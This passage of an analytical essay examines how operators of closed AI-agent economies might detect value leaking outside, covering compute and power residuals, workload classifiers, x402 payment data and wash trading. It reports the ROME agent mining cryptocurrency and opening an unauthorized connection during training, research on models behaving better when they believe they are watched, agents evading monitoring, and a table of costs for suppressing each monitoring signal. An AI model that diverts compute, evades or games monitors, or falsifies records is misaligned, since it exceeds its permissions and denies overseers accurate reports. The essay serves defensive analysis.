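Breaking the residual down by agent would help more. The average agent in the invented economy uses 10 GPU-hours a week. If 50 agents cause the whole leak, each uses an extra 40 hours a week, which is easy to see against a normal variation of about 3 hours. A model update would instead raise the use of every agent that runs the model by a similar percentage. The breakdown works poorly if the leak is spread evenly, because each of the 10,000 agents then uses only 12 extra minutes a week.

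Separate figures for each agent also stop sham jobs from hiding real ones. If other agents disguise sales of credits as 20,000 data-cleaning jobs that nobody does, the expected total rises by 2,000 hours and the economy-wide residual falls to zero. But some agents' residuals would still be too high and others' too low.

### Why energy is the coarser measure

An operator can calculate an energy residual in much the same way:

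Energy residual = metered energy − sum of (recorded tasks of each type × expected energy per task) − overhead

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) similarly divides power use into declared work, covert work and overhead, which includes idle power and cooling. A power meter measures only their total.

*ProgRouter* (2026), a paper on assigning work among agents, estimates the energy a task uses by measuring a GPU's power ten times a second, subtracting its idle power, and adding up the rest over the length of the task. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) predicted the GPU energy of agents' queries with an average error of about 10%. It also shows how much idle GPUs can add to the energy attributed to a model. In published measurements from a machine with four GPUs, about 38% of the energy attributed to two small models came from idle neighboring GPUs.

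Luo and colleagues found that the GPU's own energy reading missed 41–45% of the energy their server used, which went to the CPUs, memory, fans and power supplies. During coding tasks, the server averaged 1,406 watts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-hours would use about 70,000 kilowatt-hours.

The 2,000-hour leak would add less than 1% to this weekly total if it used GPUs that were otherwise waiting. The server's two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was generating text and about 150 watts while the agent was running other tools, so the leak would add about 650 kilowatt-hours. The server's fans used about 133 watts, and a hot week that raised fan power by 10% would add about the same amount. A meter for the whole building would also include its air conditioning.

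The energy needed for a given amount of work also varies. Luo and colleagues' server used 3.2 times as much energy per token at one request per second as at 16. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation on one type of GPU varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers involved, and by a factor of about 25 when the number format could also change.

They then calculated the most work that someone who controls a machine could hide from a power meter. They showed that this limit was between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a number format that takes less computation than the declared work's format. The limit fell to 0.059 only under several restrictions, including one that nobody can yet enforce. Agents on an operator's own machines have less freedom, since the operator usually chooses the number format. But even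 a limit of 0.059 would allow 5,900 hidden GPU-hours in 100,000, almost three times the leak in the example.

Energy readings are useful for checking the compute log because an agent can't reach a power meter on the supply cable. If the machines use much more power than their logged GPU-hours can explain, an agent may have tampered with the log.

### Recognizing the kind of work

A residual shows how much unexplained work took place but not what kind. Several research groups have tried to identify the kind of work from power or usage data, mostly to help regulators find hidden AI training.

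| Study | Data | Main result | Errors and weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables of one GPU | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference (ordinary use of a model) and non-AI work | Caught one disguised form of training only 48–88% of the time before they added a special rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Usage, power and temperature counters on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else | 3.06% false positives; 43% accuracy on the hardest disguised work |
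| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data center | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs | 1% false alarms by design; other work with a regular rhythm can look like training |

These error rates would be a serious problem in a large economy. Suppose agents secretly use 1,000 of an economy's 100,000 GPU-hours for training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training, so it would flag about 989 of those hours. It would also wrongly flag about 3,030 of the other 99,000, so only about a quarter of the flagged hours would be training.

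A different approach is to learn what approved work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one GPU. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of undeclared training and typically raised an alarm within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-hours of approved work per week would produce over 11,000 false alarms.

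The detector also depended on a complete record of approved work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the record, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. An agent economy would constantly have this problem, since agents keep taking on new kinds of jobs. When training took place while Kimpson was recording approved work, the detector could then miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. The compute residual has the same weakness. If agents were already working for outsiders when the operator measured the expected compute per task, the leak is part of the baseline.

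None of these methods can identify the customer, which is a more basic limitation. Cleaning data for an outside firm takes the same computation as cleaning it for another agent. A classifier might catch agents that use the platform's GPUs to train models or mine cryptocurrency, but most work sold to outsiders will probably look like ordinary work.

### The ROME incident

The best-documented case of an agent diverting compute is in *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. During training, the agent used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, although neither was part of its tasks.

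The first warning came early one morning, when a firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its system data and training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

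Network outflow gave the first warning, and compute use explained the added cost. The paper says the first signal did not come from "training curves", which track how a model's training is going. This doesn't show that a compute residual would have failed, because the team doesn't report calculating one. An operator would want to monitor both network outflow and compute use. Mining has to communicate with the outside, but an agent could send a customer a finished report in a single ordinary-looking message that network monitoring might miss.

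The residual might well have missed the mining anyway. The same paper explains that many GPUs sit underused during this kind of training while they wait for the slowest tasks to finish. Mining on those GPUs would not slow anything down, and a meter that counts reserved hours instead of actual use would not register it. The paper doesn't report how much compute the team lost or how long the mining went on before the first alert, so we can't tell from this case how much warning either signal would give.

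The account also comes from the team itself. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

Agents can also lose compute to outsiders without their owners knowing. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that China's cybersecurity agency CNCERT warned in June 2026 that malicious "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities, could trick users into running mining software. The compute residual would rise because value really was leaking, but an operator who banned the owner would be punishing the victim.

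## The case for watching agents move to open venues

An owner needs only a buyer and a bank account to sell credits once. Selling an agent's work outside the closed economy every week is harder, because the owner has to keep finding customers and collecting money from strangers. An open venue makes both easier, so if value is leaking routinely, some outside market should be growing, and some of the most productive agents should be appearing in it.

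The most productive agents have the most to gain from leaving. If the invented economy's gate is shared evenly, each agent can cash out up to 100 credits a week, which is everything for an agent that earns 100 but only 0.2% of earnings for one that earns 50,000. Outside customers will also want the best agents.

Open venues can also reveal outside payments that the other signals miss, because many settle payments on public blockchains, where anyone can count them. An agent that earns money on such a venue leaves a public record of those payments even if it avoids suspicious words in its messages.

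An open venue can grow without any agents leaving a closed economy, because most of its agents probably never belonged to one. To identify leakage, the closed economy's operator needs evidence of departures as well as growth on the open venue.

### Measuring departures

Suppose the 10,000 agents in the invented economy earn 400 million credits in four weeks. The operator could calculate these measures, shown with invented figures for a calm month and a month with leakage.

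| Measure | Calculation | Calm month | Leaking month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit rate | Agents that stop trading inside for four weeks ÷ all active agents | 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% | 350 ÷ 10,000 = 3.5% |
| Exit rate by earnings | What those agents used to earn ÷ all earnings | 4 million ÷ 400 million = 1% | 40 million ÷ 400 million = 10% |
| Presence in both places | Active agents known to sell on an open venue ÷ all active agents | 1% | 6% |
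| Falling inside activity | Drop in inside earnings among agents present in both places | 2% | 40% |
| Return rate | Departed agents that trade inside again within 12 weeks ÷ all departed agents | 150 ÷ 300 = 50% | 70 ÷ 350 = 20% |

Only 50 more agents leave in the leaking month, which could easily be chance. But the agents that leave had earned ten times as much, so an operator who counted only accounts would miss the change.

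Agents that move to open venues but keep their accounts are harder to notice. An owner might keep an account for the cheap compute or the good reputation while selling most of the agent's work elsewhere. The operator can compare these agents with others that do the same kind of work and have no known outside sales. If an agent's earnings on the platform fell 40% and those of similar agents fell 5%, perhaps because demand was weak, outside sales would explain at most 35 points of the agent's drop.

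The return rate helps distinguish a trial from a move. Some agents become inactive because a software update failed or their owners ran out of tasks, and many of those will come back. But the return rate takes 12 weeks to measure, so it is a lagging signal.

An agent's departure isn't necessarily leakage. An owner who closes an account and runs the agent on a home computer for outside customers is creating new value rather than taking it from the platform. It is much more suspicious when an agent's earnings on the platform fall while its use of the platform's compute stays the same.

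### How x402 works

The best-measured open venue is x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa, the web's engineers reserved the code in 1997, but it went unused because card fees made small payments uneconomic. Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402 and launched it in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it.

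When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent signs an authorization to transfer that amount in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, here $1. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits it to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers the service. Almost all of these payments use the stablecoin USDC.

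A buyer needs a wallet but no account or subscription. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives the example of Firecrawl, which sells web scraping for $0.01 per query. An agent leaving a closed economy could in principle sell its own services the same way.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, compares x402 with three other payment standards for agents. x402 is the most widely used and the only one whose full volume is visible on public blockchains. But the blockchain records the transfer without the web request behind it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses the same type of signature, so a count of such transfers is an upper limit on the number of x402 payments.

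### What $2.59 billion consisted of

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every x402 transfer on five blockchains in August 2026 and found 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion.

| Blockchain | Payments | Value | Median payment | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 339,249 | $2.33 billion | $25.61 | Moving USDC to other blockchains |
| Polygon | 8,132,190 | $136.5 million | $0.01 | A trading venue, and repeated one-cent payments |
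| Ethereum | 57,632 | $87.3 million | $72.16 | Transfers between people |
| Base | 9,698,150 | $35.9 million | $0.006 | Small payments by software, and a merchant checkout |
| Optimism | 28,100 | $245,739 | $0.001 | Small payments by software |

One contract on Arbitrum handled 88% of the money. It is a bridge that moves USDC between blockchains and is unrelated to agents buying services. Without it, the total was $317 million.

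Bitquery identified likely agent payments mainly by their small size, and two repeating patterns made up 83% of them. On Base, one wallet sent 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days, almost three a second. On Polygon, a few hundred payers sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen recipients. Bitquery estimates that there were about 2.2 million agent payments a month outside these two patterns.

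Agents on Polygon moved about $57,000 in 5.7 million payments of one cent each, which the article's list of addresses confirms. The article's summary mistakenly gives that figure as the total for Base and Polygon together. The Base wallet paid about 0.7 cents each time and, at its average pace, would have spent roughly another $55,000 in August. The two patterns together therefore moved about $112,000, still less than 0.01% of the $2.59 billion.

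### Why the estimates differ so much

Other analysts have tried to exclude payments that don't represent real purchases. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) applies the strictest filter, counting only money it can trace to a listed seller. The table compares its figure with the others.

| Source and coverage | Period | Before filtering | After filtering |
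|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery, five blockchains | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the bridge |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | Between $187,861 and $20.3 million |
| Visa and the data firm Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | | $15.0 million |
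| Levine, using two data sources | The same 30 days | $24 million or $3 million | $1.6 million |
| x402intel, Base | 30 days to October 12, 2026 | | $32,900 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found $772 million in transfers on Base with the type of signature x402 uses. Excluding transfers that weren't submitted by a known x402 facilitator removed 94% of the money but 2.5% of the payments. Bitquery didn't apply this filter, which helps explain why its one-month total is so much larger than totals covering a year or more.

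Analysts also disagree about which payments to remove. Hodge excludes wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Artemis flags wallets that pay themselves or send money in a circle. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* groups wallets by who funded them. Its upper figure counts all payments it couldn't prove fictitious, and its lower figure counts only payments from outside a seller's group to a service listed in a public catalog. The lower figure is about $20,000 per 30 days, the same order of magnitude as x402intel's.

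A filtered total can still include many payments that agents didn't make. Hodge estimates that agents paid between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The lower estimate counts only payers that varied their payments for months and either joined a public registry of agents or bought from several sellers.

Even a low total can help an operator detect leakage. If agents took 10% of the invented economy's trade, or $100,000 a week, to listed sellers on Base, those sellers' traceable receipts would rise about fourteenfold from x402intel's October level. The same $100,000 would be too small to notice in Bitquery's total. But the operator would see the rise only if the departing agents listed their services in a catalog, which they might avoid doing so that the operator can't detect them.

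### When fake trade looks like an exodus

Wash trading means paying yourself, or accounts you control, to make a market look busy. It creates a particularly confusing false alarm because it makes the outside market appear to grow quickly even if no agent has left a closed economy.

Inflating transaction counts is very cheap on x402 because the facilitator pays the network fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* calculates that those fees would total about $356,000 if someone reproduced all 136.7 million payments in its data. Services can benefit from higher counts because public rankings list them by number of transactions. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

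The monthly figures for Base show what an operator would have seen. The payment totals for October and January are the number of payers multiplied by the average amount each paid.

| Month | Payments | Distinct payers | Payments per payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 4 million | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 64.3 million | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 43.0 million | 46,791 | 920 |
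| January 2026 | About 12 million | 14,581 | 832 |

Payments rose sixteenfold between October and November while the number of payers fell by a third, so the two measures would have led an operator to opposite conclusions about whether participants were moving to the outside market or leaving it. Even in October, most payers were not agents looking for work, since that month's surge followed the launch of a speculative token called PING.

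Some accounts of x402's growth rely on raw transaction counts. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* presents 100 million cumulative transactions on Base as a significant threshold, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that 85% of Base payments stayed within a group of linked wallets.

Estimates of the artificial share vary with the period and the definition.

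| Period | Estimated share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2025 to February 7, 2026 | 64% on average, 90% on the worst day | Transactions that Artemis considered artificial |
| About 250 days after launch, or around January 2026 | 20–29%, down from about 90% early on | The same firm's estimate |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 21% provably fictitious, or 85% including other payments between linked wallets | Transactions on Base |
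| May 2025 to September 2026 | About half | Money that Hodge removed |

The first two rows come from separate articles by the research firm Four Pillars. Four Pillars (2026) took the fall in the share of artificial transactions to the 20% range as a sign that real economic activity was replacing fake trade. The other article gives a reason to doubt this. Artemis classified 3.6 million transactions as real in the last two weeks of January, and 62% of them were on Polygon. Four Pillars examined Polygon's payments from that surge and found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of them. Almost every payment was for one cent and went to the same address. The artificial share may therefore have fallen partly because the filter let a new kind of suspicious traffic through.

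Bitquery also lists that address as the recipient of Polygon's 5.7 million one-cent payments in August, so the pattern had returned, or perhaps grown, seven months later. The payments might still be legitimate. Four Pillars reports that the address belongs to a platform that charges agents for each piece of social media data they collect, and scheduled jobs can produce identical payments at regular intervals. Neither analysis could establish whether the payments were legitimate.

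Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) reported in early August that volume excluding wash trading had passed its previous peak, with most of the growth outside Base. One-cent payments couldn't explain much of a rise in dollar volume. But according to Bitquery, a single trading venue received $87.4 million of Polygon's $136.5 million in August, so a rise in Polygon's dollar volume may not come from agents buying services.

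### Sellers that keep getting paid

A seller that gets paid month after month is better evidence of a working market than a new address or a large payment total. Bitquery checked which of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment on Base in July 2026 also received one in August.

| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
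| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

Fewer than 6% of July's sellers were still active in August, compared with 97% of the busiest, so an operator who counted addresses would mostly be counting short-lived experiments. The median seller in August earned only $2.50. About 1,030 sellers received at least ten payments in July and were still active in August, which is a far more realistic estimate of the size of a market that might attract productive agents.

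Chance explains part of the difference, since a seller that averages one payment a month will get none in some months. If its payments arrived at random, it would still receive at least one in about 63% of months. The actual figure for the smallest group was 4.6%, so most of those sellers had stopped. Bitquery's records for Base begin around July 9, which may have put some sellers in too low a group but can't explain a difference this large.

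Survival alone doesn't distinguish real customers from wash traders, who also persist. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that 94% of payers in the fictitious group that were active for more than a week were still active after four weeks. The figure for customers of advertised services was 59%, because real customers try things and leave. The address on Base that received 13.2 million payments would also pass a survival test, although it had only one customer.

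The operator therefore has to check how many independent buyers each seller has. Hodge's minimum of ten buyers would exclude that address, but a wash trader can create ten wallets in minutes. Grouping wallets by their source of funds is a stronger test. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that the 112 busiest paying wallets on Base made more than half of all payments. After the study grouped linked wallets, three groups accounted for more than half.

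Grouping can also hide honest customers. A company that manages wallets for thousands of agents may fund them all from one account, so their purchases appear to come from a single buyer. For this reason, the study stops tracing funds at large shared addresses such as exchanges, but it can't rule out that some of the groups it found contain real customers.

The measured spread of buyers and sellers also depends on how an analyst identifies the payments. Bitquery thought Solana looked most like a real market, because no seller received more than 5.4% of small payments there on a sampled day in August. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that one recipient on Solana received 64.5% of payments between September 2025 and June 2026. The study counted transfers through known facilitators, while Bitquery counted any transfer of a cent or less where someone other than the sender paid the fee,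 a method it acknowledges can include spam.

The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of spending even after Visa and Artemis removed suspicious activity. To measure the market's breadth, an operator could count the sellers that at least ten separately funded buyers paid in each of the last two months. This count would be much smaller than the headline counts and would exclude each seller for at least two months after its first sale, but a wash trader would have to do considerably more work to inflate it.

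### What no ledger shows

Even with a perfect count of real buyers and sellers, the operator couldn't answer its main question, because a public ledger doesn't show whether an AI agent controls a wallet or whether that agent used to work in a closed economy.

Hodge notes that a scheduled script and an agent leave the same record. His tests assume that agents try different services and pay varying prices, while scripts repeat the same purchase, so an agent with a single job would look like a script. The busy wallet on Base paid 183,820 different prices, but all to the same address, so it looks like an agent by the price test and a script by the service test.

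Information from outside the ledger can help identify who owns a wallet. Owners can declare an agent's wallet in a public registry, but most don't. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of its agent wallet in November. Knowing a wallet's owner would help an operator only if the owner had used the same identity inside the closed economy.

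Matching agents to outside wallets by timing wouldn't work well. Nearly 50,000 of the addresses that received payments on Base in August had received none in Bitquery's July records, an average of about 1,600 a day. If an agent became inactive in the closed economy, the operator would have about 1,600 possible matches from that day alone, and the agent might have opened its outside wallet weeks earlier. Waiting to see which new sellers stay active would shorten the list, but any leak would be at least a month old by then.

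The operator could ask owners to register their outside wallets when they join, which would help it measure how many honest owners' agents are active both inside and on the open venue. To catch owners who hide their wallets, it could put a harmless, unique error in a dataset that only inside agents can use, then buy related work from sellers on the open venue. If the error appeared in a seller's work, the operator would have good evidence that material from inside had reached that seller, although a customer might have resold it, rather than an agent leaving with it.

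## The case that aggregate signals fail once they are watched

The examples so far assume that agents behave the same way whether or not the operator acts on a signal. In practice, an operator that detects leaks will ban the accounts behind them, and owners who want to keep selling credits privately will then try to avoid triggering the signal. A skeptic can argue that the signal therefore stops working just as the operator begins to rely on it.

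### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists in Britain met this problem after the monetary authorities adopted a new approach in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Statistical relationships that economists had used to predict money growth broke down. Goodhart later wrote, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), that the oil shock and a property bust might explain some of this, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked, partly as a joke, that a relationship found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

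Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a statistical relationship can be real but depend on the institutions in place when the data was collected. In an agent economy, those institutions include the operator's rules about bans.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, set out the reason more formally. Economists who compared policies usually described the economy with an equation of this kind:

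Next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shock)

Here θ stands for numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people behave. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when the policy changes. But people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, and θ summarizes those decisions, so a new policy changes θ.

One of Lucas's examples is inflation. Output tends to rise when prices rise unexpectedly, because sellers mistake part of the general increase for higher demand for their own goods. If a government keeps inflation higher to raise output permanently, sellers come to expect the higher inflation and stop making the mistake, and the extra output disappears.

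For messages in the invented economy, θ could be the share of private deals that owners arrange on the platform:

Proposals in messages = θ × private deals

Suppose owners make 300 private deals a week and arrange two-thirds of them in platform messages, so the operator sees 200 proposals. The operator starts banning accounts for such proposals, and θ, the share of private deals arranged in platform messages, falls to one-sixth. If private deals then double to 600, the operator sees only 100 proposals. Using the old θ, it would estimate that private deals had halved to 150.

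Lucas did not dispute that economists could make good short-term forecasts. They did so by constantly re-estimating their models' parameters from recent data, which works because people usually adapt slowly. An operator can do the same if it revises its estimates faster than agents and owners adapt.

"Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide them into four types.

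| Type | Why the measure fails | Example in an agent economy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing extreme readings also selects for error | The agents with the highest compute residuals include some that simply had hard jobs |
| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme values | Conversion requests track real demand until a shortage makes owners inflate them |
| Causal | The operator's own action breaks the link | Blocking messages about payment reduces the count without stopping any sales |
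| Adversarial | Someone with other goals changes the outcome | Owners stop discussing private sales on the platform after the first bans |

The adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An operator that paid agents to report private offers might similarly receive reports of staged offers.

Better statistics can reduce the first two problems, and an operator can avoid some causal failures by thinking through its own actions. The skeptic's case rests mainly on adversarial failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left these out because the language models it tested were not powerful enough to deliberately manipulate a measure. It warned that later models might be, and an operator can no longer assume that its agents are too weak to do so.

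Still, Goodhart was describing measures under pressure, and the measures chosen as targets broke down the most. A signal that only triggers an audit puts less pressure on owners than one that triggers an automatic ban, so it should stay useful for longer.

### How one transfer can outweigh a year of small leaks

Suppose 100 owners in the invented economy each sell 1,000 credits privately every week. Together they sell 5.2 million credits a year, worth $52,000 at the official rate. Another owner, whose 20 agents each earn 50,000 credits a week, saves everything for six weeks and sells all 6 million credits in a single transfer. At the same rate, that transfer is worth $60,000, more than a year of the small sales combined.

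The transfer barely affects the totals. It is one payment among about 740,000 recorded tasks and adds 6% to that week's trade. If weekly trade normally varies by about 5%, an increase of at least 6% happens by chance in about one week in nine. Trade returns to normal the next week, so no trend forms. The owner made no request at the gate, and one conversation hardly changes the rate of references to off-platform payment.

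One weakness in the comparison with currency crises is that a single owner can leave a closed agent economy without anyone else moving. In a currency crisis, many holders usually try to leave at once, and economists can observe their combined effect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of its errors, meaning how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. If the tail is long enough, optimizing the measure hard can harm the goal rather than just fail to help it. An operator that concentrated on the small sales because they moved its totals could reduce every total and still lose more value. The proof doesn't establish that leakage has such a tail, which would depend partly on how unequally owners hold credits.

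The argument is strong against totals and averages but weaker against other aggregate statistics. The week's largest payment would jump, and the share of credits held by the richest owners would rise throughout the six weeks of saving. That rise could give a warning before the transfer, although honest owners save too. The operator could also require a review of any payment above 500,000 credits.

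Neither measure helps much when the value isn't in credits. A dataset or program that took months to build can leave in one file, and the ledger may have no record of what an outside buyer would pay for it. Large escapes are also rare, which makes any warning signal hard to score. If one happened each year, an operator would need ten years to collect ten examples.

### How quickly agents might adapt

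Suppose the operator revises its thresholds every 12 weeks. If owners and agents need ten weeks to work out what leads to a ban, the signal works for ten of those 12 weeks. If they need one week, it works for only one. Every ban gives them some information, and agents can share it faster than people can.

Recent models sometimes behave differently when they have reason to think they are being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one sentence that said the task measured agent behavior reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, one model update could change how thousands of agents respond to monitoring,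 without any gradual learning that the operator could track.

Other evidence suggests that models are becoming more aware of tests. Anthropic's internal audits linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

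Developers don't have to teach this deliberately. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that, during part of o3's training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That part of the training was for general capabilities and included no alignment tests. They warn that if good behavior depends on expecting to be monitored, it may disappear wherever a model concludes that nobody is watching. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, supports that concern with evidence that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

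Other experiments found little effect from a general notice of monitoring. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gave models hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. It did in 21.8% of trials when the models were told they were being monitored and in 20.7% when they were not, a difference that could easily be chance. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among four agents and found that varying what the agents were told about observers changed their vocabulary and the length of their messages. They did not test misconduct, but their result suggests that announcing surveillance could alter the ordinary text that a message filter uses as its baseline.

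*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation did not significantly change how often they passed. Telling them what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the pass rate in opposite directions. This may be the most useful finding for an operator, since it suggests that knowing the particular measure may affect agents more than knowing they are being watched. All six models also passed less often in evaluations than in comparable real use, which complicates the skeptic's case.

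None of these experiments involved a market in which agents could learn an operator's thresholds from a series of bans. Most tested single models on set tasks, without an owner who profits from evasion. In real use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight or grading in only about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Even a rate that low could matter, since leaks may also come from a small minority of agents.

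### What it costs to keep a signal quiet

Suppressing a signal is much more expensive in some cases than in others. These are rough costs for the invented economy.

| Signal | What suppressing it requires | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Off-platform payment references | Not discussing the sale in messages that the operator reads | Almost nothing |
| Conversion demand | Making fewer requests at the gate | Up to $1 a week per agent, its even share of the gate |
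| Outside discount | Buying credits for more than other traders would pay | $500 a week to hold the price at $0.009 instead of $0.008, if sellers offer 500,000 credits |
| Compute residual | Doing less outside work on the platform's machines | The profit from the work given up |
| Movement to open venues | Doing without a public listing and reputation | The customers they would have attracted |

The $500 is a minimum, because a higher price would attract more sellers. A price set by many traders is hard for any one of them to control, but in a market with only four or five offers, one trader can move it cheaply. Metered power is even harder to suppress, because the electricity has to come from somewhere, but a meter can miss a small leak even when nobody is hiding it.

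Suppressing one signal can also raise another. In the 1970s the Bank of England used the "corset" scheme to restrain the growth of banks' deposits. According to the Bank's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), it was largely effective in containing wholesale deposits but tended to divert banking business into other channels. A skeptic can cite this as a classic failure, since the targeted figure looked fine while business moved elsewhere.

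An operator that watches several signals could learn from diversion. If proposals in messages fall by half just after a wave of bans, while the outside discount widens and the compute residual rises, leakage has probably moved rather than stopped. But this works only if the operator measures the channel owners move to. If owners arrange sales by phone and settle through banks, every signal might fall while leakage continues.

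### Secret thresholds and outside scrutiny

An operator could keep its exact thresholds private, as Artemis does with the detailed rules of the filter it uses to separate real x402 payments from artificial ones. According to Four Pillars, Artemis doesn't publish these rules because projects could try to evade them. Hsu and Arnesen's result offers some support for this approach, since it suggests that an operator could announce that it monitors for leaks without giving away much, provided it doesn't say exactly what it measures.

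When a filter's rules are secret, outsiders can't check its results. The analyst hildobby, in *NFT wash trading on Ethereum*, objected to opaque filters, asking why anyone should "rely on a metric if I don't know how it was put together", and set out to create an open method. x402watch's *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026) does the same for x402, with rules that anyone can rerun on public data. It also discloses that different language models agreed on only 78.9% of labels in a sample of 199. x402watch classed 48.9% of volume as real in early May. x402station (2026) flagged 13.4% of claimed calls as suspicious in July and acknowledged that it cannot see which wallets are linked. The two percentages measure different things, but both methods are public, so readers can find out how they differ.

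Secrecy would do more harm in a closed economy. Four Pillars could question Artemis's count of payments on Polygon because the underlying transfers were public. The operator of a closed economy would control both the rules and the data, so an owner banned over a false alarm could not show that the threshold was unreasonable.

A different objection, from Lucas, is that when a policy follows no announced pattern, people learn about it gradually and unsystematically, and nobody can predict how they will respond. Governments that want to forecast the response therefore have to tell citizens what policy they will follow. By this reasoning, secret thresholds may slow evasion but also make it harder for the operator to estimate the new θ. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the definition of a leak, the penalties and the types of data collected, while showing the current thresholds only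 to an independent auditor. The operator could publish old thresholds after replacing them.

### Checking whether a signal still works

Comparing records that different parties control makes manipulation harder. The operator keeps the ledger, a data center can supply the power readings, and a public blockchain records some outside payments. If a group of agents had a 10% chance of falsifying each of three independent records, it would have a 0.1% chance of falsifying all three. If the records all passed through the same logging software, the chance of falsifying all three could still be 10%. The falsified transcripts in the July 2026 incident show why an operator shouldn't rely on records that agents can edit.

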